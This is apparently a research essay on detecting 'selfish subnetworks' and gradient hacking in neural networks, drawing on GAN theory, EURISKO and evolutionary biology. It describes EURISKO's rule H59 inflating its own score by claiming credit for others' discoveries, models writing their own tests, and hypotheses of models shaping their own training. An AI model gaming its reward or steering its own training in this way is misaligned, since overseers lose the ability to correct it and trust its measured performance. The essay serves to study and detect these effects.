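An extra head can be useful whether or not its gradient is reversed. Liang, Thebaud and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Gradient Reversal Loss and Multitask Learning for Datasets-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection*, trained fake-speech detectors with a head that identified which dataset a recording came from. A cooperative version, whose head also classified the recording as real or fake, cut the error rate averaged across test sets by 13 per cent. A version with the gradient reversed cut the error rate on the pooled test sets by 5 per cent.

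Gradient reversal also ties the two sides' gradients together, which may be unhelpful. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) found that reversal worked less well in a language model than training the classifier and the main network in alternating phases. The paper suggests that one side should get large gradients when the other gets small ones. For example, a classifier that is nearly always right has little left to learn, but that is when the features most need to change. A similar problem led Goodfellow and colleagues to alter the generator's loss.

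### A rule that took credit for other rules' discoveries

None of these flipped parts gains anything from raising the loss. An early artificial-intelligence program without a neural network did produce a part that gained while harming the system. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes this program, which searched for new ideas in areas such as mathematics and chip design. Its fleets won two national tournaments of a space-battle game. The program applied rules of thumb, some of which could write or modify other rules.

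Each rule in Eurisko had a score called Worth, between 0 and 1,000, and other things being equal the program preferred rules with a higher Worth. It also recorded which person or rule had created each idea. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own* reports that these records all named Lenat at first, but that rules' names gradually replaced his.

One of the first rules the program wrote, H59, soon had a Worth of nearly 999. Lenat could not see why, so he monitored it and found that whenever the program made a conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

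The rules had access to the program's code, so they could have changed an ordinary safeguard too. Lenat eventually put a small part of the code out of their reach. Another faulty rule, which directed the program to delete all machine-written rules, needed no such fix because it was one of the first rules deleted. Lenat's account of H59 is a short anecdote, without figures for how much useful work the rule displaced. Still, it shows that part of a system can succeed by corrupting the measure of its own contribution, without any model of the system or plan to deceive it.

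Each rule in EURISKO had a score and a record of credit that the rules could edit, and a rule with a high score was more likely to be used. Weights trained by ordinary gradient descent have none of these features. A weight's next change depends only on the current slope of the loss, and the code that calculates this change lies outside the network, much like Lenat's protected code.

A part of a network can still affect its own updates through what it computes. For instance, a ReLU unit that outputs zero for every example receives no gradient, so its incoming weights stop changing. But this only preserves the unit, whereas H59 got credit for work it had not done. Language models that write both programs and the tests for them come closer to H59, because the same weights produce the programs and help determine their reward.

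## Tests that could reveal a selfish subnetwork

Without a record of credit like EURISKO's, a researcher looking for a selfish subnetwork must rely on indirect signs. The researcher can borrow four tests from systems with built-in conflict: retrain one part with the rest fixed, look for rotation in the gradients, change one part's learning rate, and combine saved versions of one part with earlier and later versions of the rest. Each test has some support from GANs or small games, but each can go wrong, sometimes by flagging an ordinary network.

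### Retraining one part while the rest stays fixed

If two components have opposed objectives and one of them trains alone for a while, it should gain at the other's expense. For a zero-sum game, the duality gap adds up what both sides could gain in this way. Let M be a GAN's score, which the discriminator raises and the generator lowers. Then

duality gap = (highest M that any discriminator could reach against the current generator) − (lowest M that any generator could reach against the current discriminator)

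The gap is never negative, and it is zero at a Nash equilibrium.

Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, turned this definition into a practical measurement. They copied both networks, trained the copied discriminator against the frozen generator and the copied generator against the frozen discriminator, and subtracted the two final scores. They used separate portions of the data for training, retraining and scoring so that overfitting would not distort the result. On CIFAR-10 the measurement took 27 seconds, compared with 120 for the FID.

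They also proved that, for networks of unlimited capacity, the gap is at least as large as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the real and generated data, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For example, if the data form eight equal clusters, the gap is at least 0.50 for a generator that reproduces one cluster perfectly and at least 0.22 for one that reproduces four. The gap can reach zero only if the generator covers all eight.

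In experiments on mixtures of 8, 20 and 25 clusters, the gap went to zero when training succeeded. When the generator kept jumping between clusters, the gap was large and oscillated. A GAN trained on handwritten digits instead collapsed to a single digit and stayed there. Its gap was flat but well above zero, so a researcher watching only for oscillation would have missed the collapse. In another run, the gap stayed low until about step 40,000, then climbed as the generator collapsed.

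The gap measures distance from equilibrium, not conflict. Two half-trained networks that share a loss could both gain a lot from retraining, while an ideal GAN at equilibrium has a gap of zero even though its objectives are fully opposed. To detect conflict, the researcher also has to record the loss of the component that stays fixed. The objectives are opposed at that point if this loss rises while the other component trains, and not if it falls.

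The estimate has errors of its own, and the two-weight game used earlier to show the effect of learning speeds illustrates two of them:

f = −x²/2 + 2xy − y²/2

where x lowers f and y raises it. The origin is not an equilibrium, because x could gain by moving away while y stays put. But the slope there is exactly zero, so gradient descent on x never starts and the estimated gap is zero. Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues (2020), in *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training*, identified this problem in GANs. Their remedy is to move the copied weights slightly in a random direction before retraining them. They report that the corrected estimate is better at telling convergence from collapse and divergence.

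The corrected test can make the other error. It would report a gain for x even when y learns fast enough for training to settle at the origin. The same thing happens with real images. Sidheekh, Aimen and Krishnan (2021), in *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap*, trained a GAN on CIFAR-10 until its images were good, then kept training only the generator. The generator's loss fell, but its images got visibly worse. A GAN that works well can therefore have a large gap.

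Their alternative, the proximal duality gap, lets the discriminator make a limited reply before it counts the generator's gain. In the two-weight game with y at 0, a simplified version scores a move by x as

highest value, over all replies y′, of f(x, y′) − λy′² = x²/(λ + ½) − x²/2

where λ is the price of replying. If λ is below 1.5, this is positive for every move away from 0, so x has nothing to gain and the gap is zero. At a higher price y can barely respond, and x's apparent gain returns.

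These tests require an objective for each part. In an ordinary network the researcher would have to guess one, and almost any guess produces a positive result. If you retrain one layer to make its own activity as large as possible, the network's loss will probably rise, but that only shows that high activity in that layer is bad for the network, not that the original training ever favoured it. A convincing result would need separate evidence that the part had been getting better at the proposed objective during normal training, and that this harmed the network's performance.

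Testing every possible part is out of the question, since a network with only 100 units has about 10³⁰ possible groups of units.

### Rotation in the raw gradients

Researchers can look for rotation without specifying an objective for each part. When all the weights follow the gradient of one loss, the Jacobian is symmetric and its eigenvalues are real, so an imaginary part is evidence that they don't all follow one loss. The test is done with training paused, by computing the direction in which the gradients would move the weights. Berard and colleagues first checked that the whole field was close to zero, because one network's gradient can be small while the other is still learning. They then computed the largest eigenvalues or the path-angle. They also measured the path-angle for an ordinary minimization problem and did not find the bump that marks rotation in GANs.

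A strong gradient penalty can hide a conflict from the eigenvalues, but it is possible to test the symmetry directly instead. Let F(w) be the update field at weights w, let u and v be two random directions, and let ε be a small number. Then compute

asymmetry = u · [F(w + εv) − F(w)]/ε − v · [F(w + εu) − F(w)]/ε

With a single loss, this quantity is zero for every choice of u and v, apart from small numerical errors. It is −2 in the game f = xy when u points along x and v along y. It is −1 at the solution of the Dirac-GAN, however strong the penalty on the discriminator. The calculation needs only three evaluations of the field.

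F has to be the raw gradient, computed on the same examples each time. The optimizer's actual steps can cycle even when there is only one loss and therefore no conflict. For example, suppose a single weight x has the loss ½x², and the optimizer uses a step size of 0.1 and momentum of 0.9, so that each step keeps nine-tenths of the previous velocity. Starting from 1, the weight overshoots zero, swings back, and completes a cycle about every 20 steps, with each cycle a little over a third the size of the last. This cycling comes from the momentum, since the raw update is −x and its Jacobian is just the number −1.

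In general, with momentum β, a weight on a bowl-shaped loss swings back and forth if

step size × curvature > (1 − √β)²

provided that the steps are not so large that training diverges. For β = 0.9 the right-hand side is only 0.0026, so this is common in practice. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021), in *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, resumed the training of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, long after its accuracy had levelled off. The weights kept moving. When the researchers plotted position against velocity along two directions of different curvature, both graphs showed noisy clockwise rotation, at different speeds. At their default settings, a step size of 0.0001 and momentum of 0.9, the formula predicts swings in any direction with a curvature above about 26.

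Noise can cause circulation without any momentum. Training usually estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples, and the errors in these estimates are much larger in some directions than in others. Suppose the loss for two weights x and y is x² + xy + y², and the noise disturbs only x. After a kick to (1, 0), gradient descent pulls y below zero on the way back to the minimum, and after a kick to (−1, 0) it pulls y above zero. Both return paths bend clockwise, so the weights circulate clockwise on average. If the noise disturbed both weights equally, there would be no net circulation.

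Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Performs Variational Inference*, argue that the weights of real networks can keep circulating while they descend a single loss. They found that the gradient noise was confined to roughly 1 per cent of the possible directions. They also trained a small network on shrunken images of handwritten digits for 100,000 passes through the data, detected slow periodic components in the movement of its weights, and concluded that the weights travel in closed loops. Kunin and colleagues dispute the closed loops. They argue that a large network has many oscillations whose periods share no common multiple, so the path should wander over a surface without ever closing. On either account, a researcher who tracked only the path of the weights could mistake their circulation for a contest between two parts of the network.

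The raw field avoids these false alarms but can produce others. For instance, BYOL's field is asymmetric even though its two networks are not opposed. An asymmetric field shows only that the updates don't descend a single loss with equal learning rates. Researchers already know that an ordinary network trained on exact gradients has a symmetric field, so this test is more useful for complicated training pipelines, where a reward or filter may depend on the model's own outputs.

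### Changing one part's learning rate

A minimum of a single loss stays stable even if some weights learn faster than others, as long as the steps are small and the minimum has no flat directions. A solution held in place by two opposed parts may become unstable when their relative learning rates change. To test for this, a researcher could slightly disturb a trained network's weights, resume training with one group of weights learning faster than the rest, and see whether the loss returns to its old level.

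The two-weight network of Ninou and colleagues makes a good example. Let the correct product of the weights be 1, and let w₁ learn at rate 1. At the solution (0.5, 2), an error grows or shrinks at these rates:

| Learning rate of w₂ | Ordinary w₂ | Flipped w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.25 | −3.75 |
| 10 | −6.5 | −1.5 |
| 16 | −8 | 0 |
| 20 | −9 | +1 |

At equal rates, the flipped network looks almost as stable as the ordinary one. Speeding up w₂ makes the ordinary network recover faster and the flipped one recover more slowly. At a rate of 16, the flipped network no longer recovers at all. Every eigenvalue in this example is real, so a search for rotation at the solution would have found none.

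The test has to both raise and lower the suspected part's learning rate relative to the rest of the network, because some solutions become unstable when the part learns more slowly. Slowing down the rest of the network is safer than speeding up the part, because it produces the same ratio without making any step larger, so overshooting is less likely to cause a false alarm. Plain gradient descent is the best choice because Adam, a popular optimizer that adjusts each weight's step size separately, would change the ratio during the test. Berard and colleagues also found that Adam sometimes took GANs to unstable points.

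Flat directions also complicate the test, because after a disturbance the weights may settle at different values that work equally well. The loss is therefore a better guide than the distance from the old weights.

There is little evidence from full-sized systems. In their 2020 experiments, Sidheekh and colleagues made GANs converge, collapse or diverge by varying the two networks' learning rates and the order of their updates. This fits the theory, but because they varied both, the results do not isolate the effect of the rates. Even in simple games, the test cannot detect opposed parts at a strict Nash equilibrium, because they stay stable at every ratio of learning rates.

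### Pairing saved versions across time

When both sides of a contest improve at the same pace, the score between them may hardly change. Biologists face this problem with hosts and parasites. Koskella and Parr (2015), in *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere*, explain that if researchers test hosts only against parasites from the same date, a counter-adaptation may offset each new adaptation, and neither side seems to evolve. Researchers can avoid this problem with a time-shift experiment, in which they preserve samples from several dates, then expose hosts from one date to parasites from earlier, the same and later dates.

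Koskella and Parr froze leaves from eight horse chestnut trees each month from June to September. They tested 768 bacterial samples from September against 32 populations of phages (viruses that infect bacteria), one for each tree and month. The bacteria resisted phages from earlier months better than phages from September, regardless of which earlier month or tree the phages came from. The earlier leaves might have contained fewer phages, so Koskella and Parr also tested July and September bacteria against the same July phages. The September bacteria were more resistant than the July bacteria.

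The pattern of results can show what kind of contest is under way. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* (Penczykowski, Laine and Koskella, 2015) distinguishes arms races, in which each side keeps getting better against all past opponents, from fluctuating selection, in which each side does best against recent opponents and loses its advantage over older ones. In a laboratory experiment it describes, bacteria were most resistant to the ancestral phages and least resistant to phages from 15 bacterial generations in the future, as in an arms race. But phages from chestnut trees were best at infecting bacteria from a month or two earlier and worse at infecting those from four months earlier, as in fluctuating selection. The two sides of one interaction can therefore show different patterns.

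The game f = xy produces fluctuating selection exactly. Its weights, x and y, move around a circle, which we can assume has radius 1. If we pair x from one moment with y from another and average over a full cycle, the average value of f is half the sine of the angle the weights travel between the two moments.

| Saved version of y | Average f | Who does better |
|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters of a turn earlier | +0.5 | y |
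| Half a turn earlier | 0 | Neither |
| Quarter of a turn earlier | −0.5 | x |
| Same moment | 0 | Neither |
| Quarter of a turn later | +0.5 | y |

Pairing x and y from the same moment shows no sign of a contest, and neither does pairing versions half a turn apart. Biologists have run into the second problem too. Researchers revived water fleas and a bacterial parasite from layers of lake sediment and found that the parasite did best against hosts from its own layer, not earlier ones. Penczykowski and colleagues report that, according to the researchers' model, the layers may have been too far apart in time to capture the changes. Penczykowski and colleagues recommend testing several intervals.

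Results can also depend on what researchers measure. *Population size impacts host–pathogen coevolution* reports that time-shift patterns in host fertility differed between large and small populations, but the data on host deaths showed no significant difference.

Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) ran a similar experiment with a GAN in *Skill Rating for Generative Models*. They saved 20 versions of a generator and a discriminator from one training run on photographs of house numbers, then played every generator against every discriminator. A generator scored a win each time the discriminator misjudged an image, real or fake, so a discriminator couldn't win by calling everything fake. Later generators did better overall, and the improvement roughly matched an independent measure of image quality.

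Olsson and colleagues also converted the results into skill ratings like those used in chess. The ratings still tracked progress when the researchers left out matches between versions from distant points in training, whereas the average win rate did not. But those matches are worth keeping for detecting conflict, because a single rating per player can't represent a cycle. A player's rating also depends on the other players in the tournament. Because the discriminators judge one image at a time, a generator that keeps producing the same convincing image can score well.

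An equivalent test in an ordinary network would transplant the suspected part from one saved version into another and measure the loss. If the rest of the network had learned to suppress a harmful part, the part should do more damage in an earlier version that lacked the suppressor, much as crosses between populations expose hidden meiotic drivers. But a transplant may raise the loss anyway, because weights that trained together depend on one another. The researcher would therefore need to transplant random groups of weights of the same size from the same layers, and check whether the suspected part raised the loss more than the random groups did in earlier versions but not in later ones. Even then, the part might do badly in an earlier version because it relies on something that version had not yet learned.

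### Calibrating the tests on known cases

Researchers should try these tests on networks where the answer is known before applying them to one that might contain a selfish part. They could run all four on an ordinary network, a GAN, and a network in which they have flipped a known share of the updates. This is a proposal, but earlier studies cover parts of it. Berard and colleagues compared GANs with an ordinary minimization problem, and Ninou and colleagues varied the share of flipped units, though to study learning rather than detection.

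Theory suggests what to expect:

| Measurement | Ordinary network | GAN | GAN with a strong gradient penalty | Network with some flipped weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the others when one part trains alone | Their loss falls or stays the same | Their loss rises, except at equilibrium | Their loss rises, except at equilibrium | The network's loss rises if the flipped weights train alone |
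| Imaginary eigenvalues | None | Usually some | Possibly none | Depends on where in training |
| Asymmetry of the raw field | Zero | Not zero | Not zero | Not zero |
| Stability when learning rates change | Unchanged | May change | May change | May change |
| Pairing across time | No different from random groups of weights | Arms race or cycles | Little change near the solution | No clear prediction |

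The flipped network is especially useful because experimenters can adjust the amount of conflict in it. Two weights have equal and opposite effects on each other's updates only if exactly one of them is flipped. If experimenters flip a random fraction α of the weights, the chance that a given pair has exactly one flipped weight is about 2α(1 − α). The antisymmetric part of the Jacobian is expected to account for the same share of the sum of its squared off-diagonal entries.

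| Share of weights flipped | Expected antisymmetric share |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1 in 1,010 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% |
| All | 0 |

The second row matches the size of the network in which Ninou and colleagues flipped one weight and found that learning sped up. An asymmetry of 0.2 per cent is small, but an ordinary network should show none beyond numerical error, so a careful measurement should detect it. If the measured values did not follow this curve, something would be wrong with the method.

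The trials should also vary momentum and batch size, to confirm that neither produces a false alarm in the raw field. Ideally, one person would prepare the networks and another would test them without knowing which were which. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5 per cent takes about 60 ordinary networks with no false alarms.

If selfish subnetworks are rare, most positive results from a fairly accurate test can be false alarms. Suppose a test detects 90 per cent of selfish subnetworks and raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of ordinary networks. If one network in a hundred contained a selfish subnetwork, only about 15 per cent of the positive results would be correct.

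## Does a lack of conflict signs show that a network has no selfish parts?

Suppose a researcher tests an ordinary network for rotation, asymmetry and the other signs of conflict, and finds none. It is tempting to reason as follows:

1. Parts with opposed objectives leave recognizable signs.
2. Networks trained on one fixed loss do not show those signs.
3. Therefore, networks trained on one fixed loss contain no selfish parts.

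The conclusion may be true, but these premises give it almost no support. A better argument starts from how training calculates each weight's update.

### Conflicts that leave few signs

Complete opposition doesn't have to produce rotation. In a variant of an example by Letcher and colleagues, one player controls x and has the loss x² − y², while the other controls y and has the loss y² − x². The game is zero-sum, but x changes at the rate −2x and y at −2y, exactly as if both players were descending x² + y². The Jacobian is symmetric, and the solution is stable at every ratio of learning rates. The opposition appears only in the losses, so a researcher would have to know them to measure it. If only the first player trains, starting from (1, 1), its loss falls from 0 to −1 and the other player's rises from 0 to 1.

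Engineers can also deliberately suppress the signs of a conflict. Gradient penalties in GANs do this while leaving the two networks' objectives opposed. But for R3GAN, Huang and colleagues proved only that the weights return to the solution after a small disturbance. The weights might still rotate as they return, so the eigenvalues might still reveal the conflict.

Biology has a clearer case in Segregation Distorter, a driving chromosome in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. It kills sperm carrying the matching chromosome if that chromosome has enough copies of a certain DNA repeat. In *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter* (2025), Chang, Handler and colleagues crossed one such driver into 90 strains descended from a North Carolina population. Without suppressors, all of a male's offspring inherited the driver. One strong suppressor on the X chromosome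 cut this to about 55 per cent. That would look unremarkable in a sample of 100 offspring, where the share inheriting an ordinary gene is expected to be half but varies by about 5 percentage points by chance.

Of the 88 strains with enough repeats to be vulnerable, 74 weakened the driver. The crosses showed that about half the strains had suppressors on the X chromosome, but a search for DNA variants associated with resistance found no clear candidates there. Chang and colleagues suggest that several strong suppressors masked one another. Finding a suppressor doesn't prove that a driver is present, because suppressors are also common in a Texas population without Segregation Distorter.

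The review *Selfish genetic elements* adds that a driver can become hidden once it has spread to every member of a population, because no fair alternative remains to compare it with. Crosses between species can expose both kinds of hidden driver. *Gene flow mediates the role of sex chromosome meiotic drive* describes a small region of the X chromosome from the fly *Drosophila mauritiana* that caused a modest excess of daughters when researchers moved it into *Drosophila simulans*.

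### A single loss guarantees the missing rotation

With exact gradients, an ordinary network has a symmetric Jacobian whatever its circuits do. Suppose a network's output is u + v, the correct output is 1, and the loss is

L = ½(1 − u − v)²

One solution is u = 1 and v = 0. Another is u = 4 and v = −3, where v pushes the output in the wrong direction and u makes up for it. In both cases the loss is zero and the Jacobian has the rows (−1, −1) and (−1, −1). Its eigenvalues, −2 and 0, are real, so there is no rotation in either case. Looking for rotation therefore cannot distinguish a network with a counterproductive part from one without.

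If 1 per cent of ordinary networks contained a selfish part, those networks would all pass an accurate test for rotation, and so would the other 99 per cent. A network that passed would therefore still have a 1 per cent chance of containing a selfish part.

EleutherAI's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* explains that the loss landscape, the surface that gives the loss for every setting of the weights, never changes if the training data is fixed. The weights only determine the network's position on it. People often imagine that an agent inside the network could reshape the landscape because they are picturing a slice of it. If one part's weights are held fixed, they determine what loss the remaining weights face. In real training, that part's weights move too, so the slice keeps changing. The Jacobian is symmetric across the whole landscape, so its symmetry can't show whether the network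 at a particular point has a selfish part.

### A part can gain influence through the network's outputs

The argument also assumes that a selfish part would need its own training signal. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes another possibility. It uses the term "cognitive pattern" for a computation inside an AI that influences its actions, such as a circuit that makes a robot reach for nearby rubbish. If reaching for rubbish earns reward, reinforcement learning strengthens the circuits that made the robot more likely to do it. A pattern can therefore gain influence through the behaviour it causes, even though one reward trains the whole network.

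Suppose two weights add 2 and 1 to the score for an action, so that the network takes it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−3)), or 0.95. If the action earns a reward R, the basic update raises each weight by

η × R × (1 − 0.95)

The update strengthens both weights equally, regardless of what they do in other situations. If the second weight belongs to a circuit that causes bad behavior in situations absent from training, the update still strengthens that circuit.

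This makes the absence of conflict signs weaker evidence that a network has no selfish parts, but it does not show that a selfish part would form. The circuit gained influence by helping to earn reward, so it did not persist at the expense of the training objective. The harm would come later, or from a reward that measured the wrong thing. The behavioral selection model also leaves a lot out. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that an AI's own reflection and deliberation might matter more to its motivations than this kind of selection.

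### In ordinary training, no part has its own update signal

A stronger case for the conclusion comes from the training procedure. Divide the weights of any system into groups A and B, and let |g|² be the sum of the squared slopes for a group. With very small steps and equal learning rates, the score changes at these rates:

ordinary network: dL/dt = −|g_A|² − |g_B|²
network with B flipped: dL/dt = −|g_A|² + |g_B|²
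GAN, with A the generator and B the discriminator: dV/dt = −|g_A|² + |g_B|²

By design, training moves one group of weights in the flipped network and the GAN in the direction that raises the loss. In the ordinary network, no group's movement contributes a rise in the loss, however one divides the weights. A researcher can establish this from the training code alone. It rules out a part that training pushes to raise the loss, but not an unhelpful part that happened to form and that training failed to remove.

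*Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that training would remove nearly all selfish parts. Gradient descent calculates the slope of the loss for every weight at once, so no part connected to the loss in the usual way is shielded from updates. It changes the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, not just in any direction that reduces it. It also keeps no record of which parts were useful earlier, so past usefulness does not protect a part that later does harm. (Momentum retains recent gradients, but not a record of which parts were useful.) And because gradient descent uses only the slopes at the current point, bad effects further away do not stop it from making a change.

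If one part makes another produce a wrong answer, training changes the first part's inputs and inner workings, the connection between the two, the second part's response, and that response's effect on the output. Suppose a wrong contribution to the output is the product of five weights, all equal to 1, and the loss is half the square of that product. The slope of the loss with respect to each weight is then 1. One training step of size 0.05 lowers each weight to 0.95 and the product to 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. If training could change only one of the weights, the product would fall only to 0.95.

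Conjecture contrasts this with genetic algorithms, which make random changes and keep those that help overall. Suppose one change lowers the loss by 3 through one part and raises it by 1 through another. A genetic algorithm may keep the whole change because the loss falls by 2. Gradient descent adjusts the parts separately, so it can keep the improvement and reverse the harm. Natural selection also acts on genes in combination, which helps explain why a harmful gene can spread with the genes it is linked to.

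The case has not been proved. It rests partly on Conjecture's failure to build a small example of such a part by hand, which Conjecture admits could reflect a lack of creativity. *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* describes a similar failed attempt, in which gradient descent kept altering the part that was supposed to stay stable. Practical training also departs from the ideal in several ways that might let an unhelpful part last longer. Conjecture expects that researchers can monitor most of these departures without understanding the network's inner workings.

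### Parts that persist because they resist change

Elmore suggests that a circuit might survive because disturbing it would raise the loss, which seems to contradict Conjecture's argument. The network with u = 4 and v = −3 shows how a circuit could survive this way. Changing v by 0.1 in either direction raises the loss from 0 to 0.005, so v looks protected. Training could remove v without raising the loss by moving both weights together towards u = 1 and v = 0, but this wouldn't lower the loss either, so there is no gradient pushing the weights in that direction.

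A common addition to the loss, a penalty on large weights, supplies a reason. With the penalty

(λ/2)(u² + v²)

the difference between u and v shrinks as e^(−λt), and both weights approach 1/(2 + λ). If λ is 0.01, the difference falls from 7 to about 2.6 after 100 units of time. The counterproductive part then disappears, but slowly.

Conjecture and Elmore disagree less than they seem to, because gradient descent corrects each part in proportion to how much changing it would reduce the loss at that moment. In the example with five weights, if each weight were 0.1 instead of 1, the wrong contribution would be 0.00001 and the slope for each weight would be a billionth. Training would hardly change the weights, which would have little effect on the output anyway.

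A selfish part could also persist at a local minimum even if it measurably raises the loss. *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* imagines a network that always gives the best output and has a loss of 0, and another that gives it 99 per cent of the time, does something dangerous the rest of the time, and has a loss of 0.1. If both are local minima, training could settle at the worse one. The post considers this unlikely because bad local minima seem to be rare in large networks, but acknowledges having no rigorous argument for this. Even the lowest possible loss would not rule out a selfish part, because a network could classify every training image correctly and still contain a circuit that responds only to an input training never includes.

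Persisting through training is also a much weaker effect than the spread of a meiotic driver. If a harmless driver starts as 1 per cent of the copies of a gene and passes to 95 per cent of the offspring of carriers of either sex, it makes up about 22 per cent of the copies after five generations of random mating. A circuit that merely resists change is still one circuit after any number of training steps. Gradient descent on fixed data has no equivalent of the driver's copying, so there is less reason to think that a network contains parts that spread than parts that persist.

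### Two networks that behave identically

A researcher could receive two networks that give the same output for every input, one trained normally and the other trained with some of its gradients secretly reversed. For example, the second could be the flipped two-weight network of Ninou and colleagues. Both networks then multiply the input by w₁w₂, the correct multiplier is 1, and both finish training at w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2.

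| Evidence | Ordinary training | w₂'s gradient reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Correct | Correct |
| Final weights | (0.5, 2) | (0.5, 2) |
| Starting weights | (0, 1.94) | (0, 2.06) |
| Loss during training | Falls steadily from 0.5 to 0 | Falls steadily from 0.5 to 0 |
| Path of w₂ | Rises to 2 | Falls to 2 |
| After a small disturbance, with the original training code and w₂ learning 20 times as fast | Returns to a solution nearby | Moves away |

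The final weights are identical, so inspecting the finished networks could not tell them apart. The loss records would not help much either, because in the reversed network w₂ always pushes the loss up but w₁ pushes it down faster, so the loss still falls. Resuming training with the researcher's own, ordinary code would also reveal nothing. The researcher would need the original training code or saved versions of the weights. Ordinary training keeps w₁² − w₂² constant, while reversed training keeps w₁² + w₂² constant, so with small steps even one earlier version would be enough to tell which was used.

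Final weights can sometimes be evidence against a hidden reversal. If both networks had finished at (2, 0.5), the researcher could nearly rule out a reversal, because that solution is unstable when w₂'s gradient is reversed. In a large network, many training histories could end at similar weights, so this evidence would be harder to interpret.

A network's training history matters for deciding whether a part survived at the network's expense, but two networks with the same weights will behave identically from then on unless someone trains them further. The same is not true of networks known only to have behaved alike during training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* gives the example of three AIs that may act the same way in training and differently afterwards. One seeks reward, one seeks long-term power, and one has a collection of narrower aims that happen to earn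 reward. Their weights would differ, so researchers could in principle tell them apart by testing them in new situations or studying their inner workings, but not from a training record that showed only their behaviour.

### When a model's outputs become its training data

Conjecture limits its argument to data that the network cannot influence. In reinforcement learning, an agent's actions determine which situations it learns from, and in some language-model systems, one role writes the problems that another practises on. The weights then affect the loss both directly and through the data. If each update treats the latest data as fixed, it ignores the effect through the data, and the Jacobian may not be symmetric.

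Suppose a model makes two predictions, x and y, and people react to them in such a way that the first outcome becomes y and the second becomes −x. Training on the squared error, with the outcomes held fixed, gives the updates

speed of x = y − x
speed of y = −x − y

The Jacobian has eigenvalues −1 ± i, so the predictions spiral towards zero. Both weights are trained to reduce prediction error, and neither has an adversary. Rotation is now possible, but it may come from the way the data respond rather than from a selfish part.

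Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, found a similar asymmetry in a standard reinforcement-learning update. In their example, an agent must make the right choice twice to earn a reward of 1. Separate weights control the probabilities of the two right choices, p₁ and p₂. With a discount factor of 0.9, the policy's value is 0.9p₁p₂. Many algorithms leave out the discount for the time of each choice, which makes the second weight's update about 11 per cent too large. The second weight then affects the first one's update only nine-tenths as much as the first affects the second's, so the Jacobian is asymmetric, although both updates always raise the reward.

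That error is harmless, but the error in another of their examples is disastrous. A single weight sets the probability p of choosing the same action in every situation. In the first situation, the action increases the immediate reward by 2. In the second, it reduces the immediate reward by 4 but leads to a much larger reward later. With a discount factor of 0, the correct update uses only the first situation and raises p. The common update adds the two immediate effects and lowers p towards zero. If p starts at 0.5, the average total reward falls from 0 towards −99, the worst possible result. The policy has only one weight, so no part of it is exploiting another. Nota and Thomas found that implementations of eight popular algorithms all leave out the discount, though they caution that each algorithm has other features that affect the result.

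The loop can also copy a model's habits, which training on fixed data cannot do. *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* describes a hypothetical model whose funny outputs people repost, which puts them in its later training data. Suppose 10 per cent of its outputs are jokes, people repost jokes three times as often as anything else, and each round of training reproduces the mix of reposted text. The share of jokes rises to 25 per cent, then 50, then 75. The model could fit its data perfectly in every round, so its loss would not show that it was becoming less useful. According to the post, this is unlikely to be a serious problem in practice, since the process is slow and people share jokes anyway.

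*Did Claude 3 Opus align itself via gradient hacking?* discusses a hypothesis about Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which often explained its good intentions in its answers. If training rewarded those answers, it may also have strengthened whatever inside the model produced the explanations, making the intentions more robust. According to the post, the model probably did not do this deliberately in ordinary training. The evidence comes mainly from the finished model's writing and from experiments on other models, so it does not show that this happened. If it did, the pattern spread through the model's outputs but was not selfish, because it made the model behave better.

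Fresh outside data can limit such a loop. If half the data in each training round of the joke example came from the original mixture, the share of jokes would level off at about 37 per cent.
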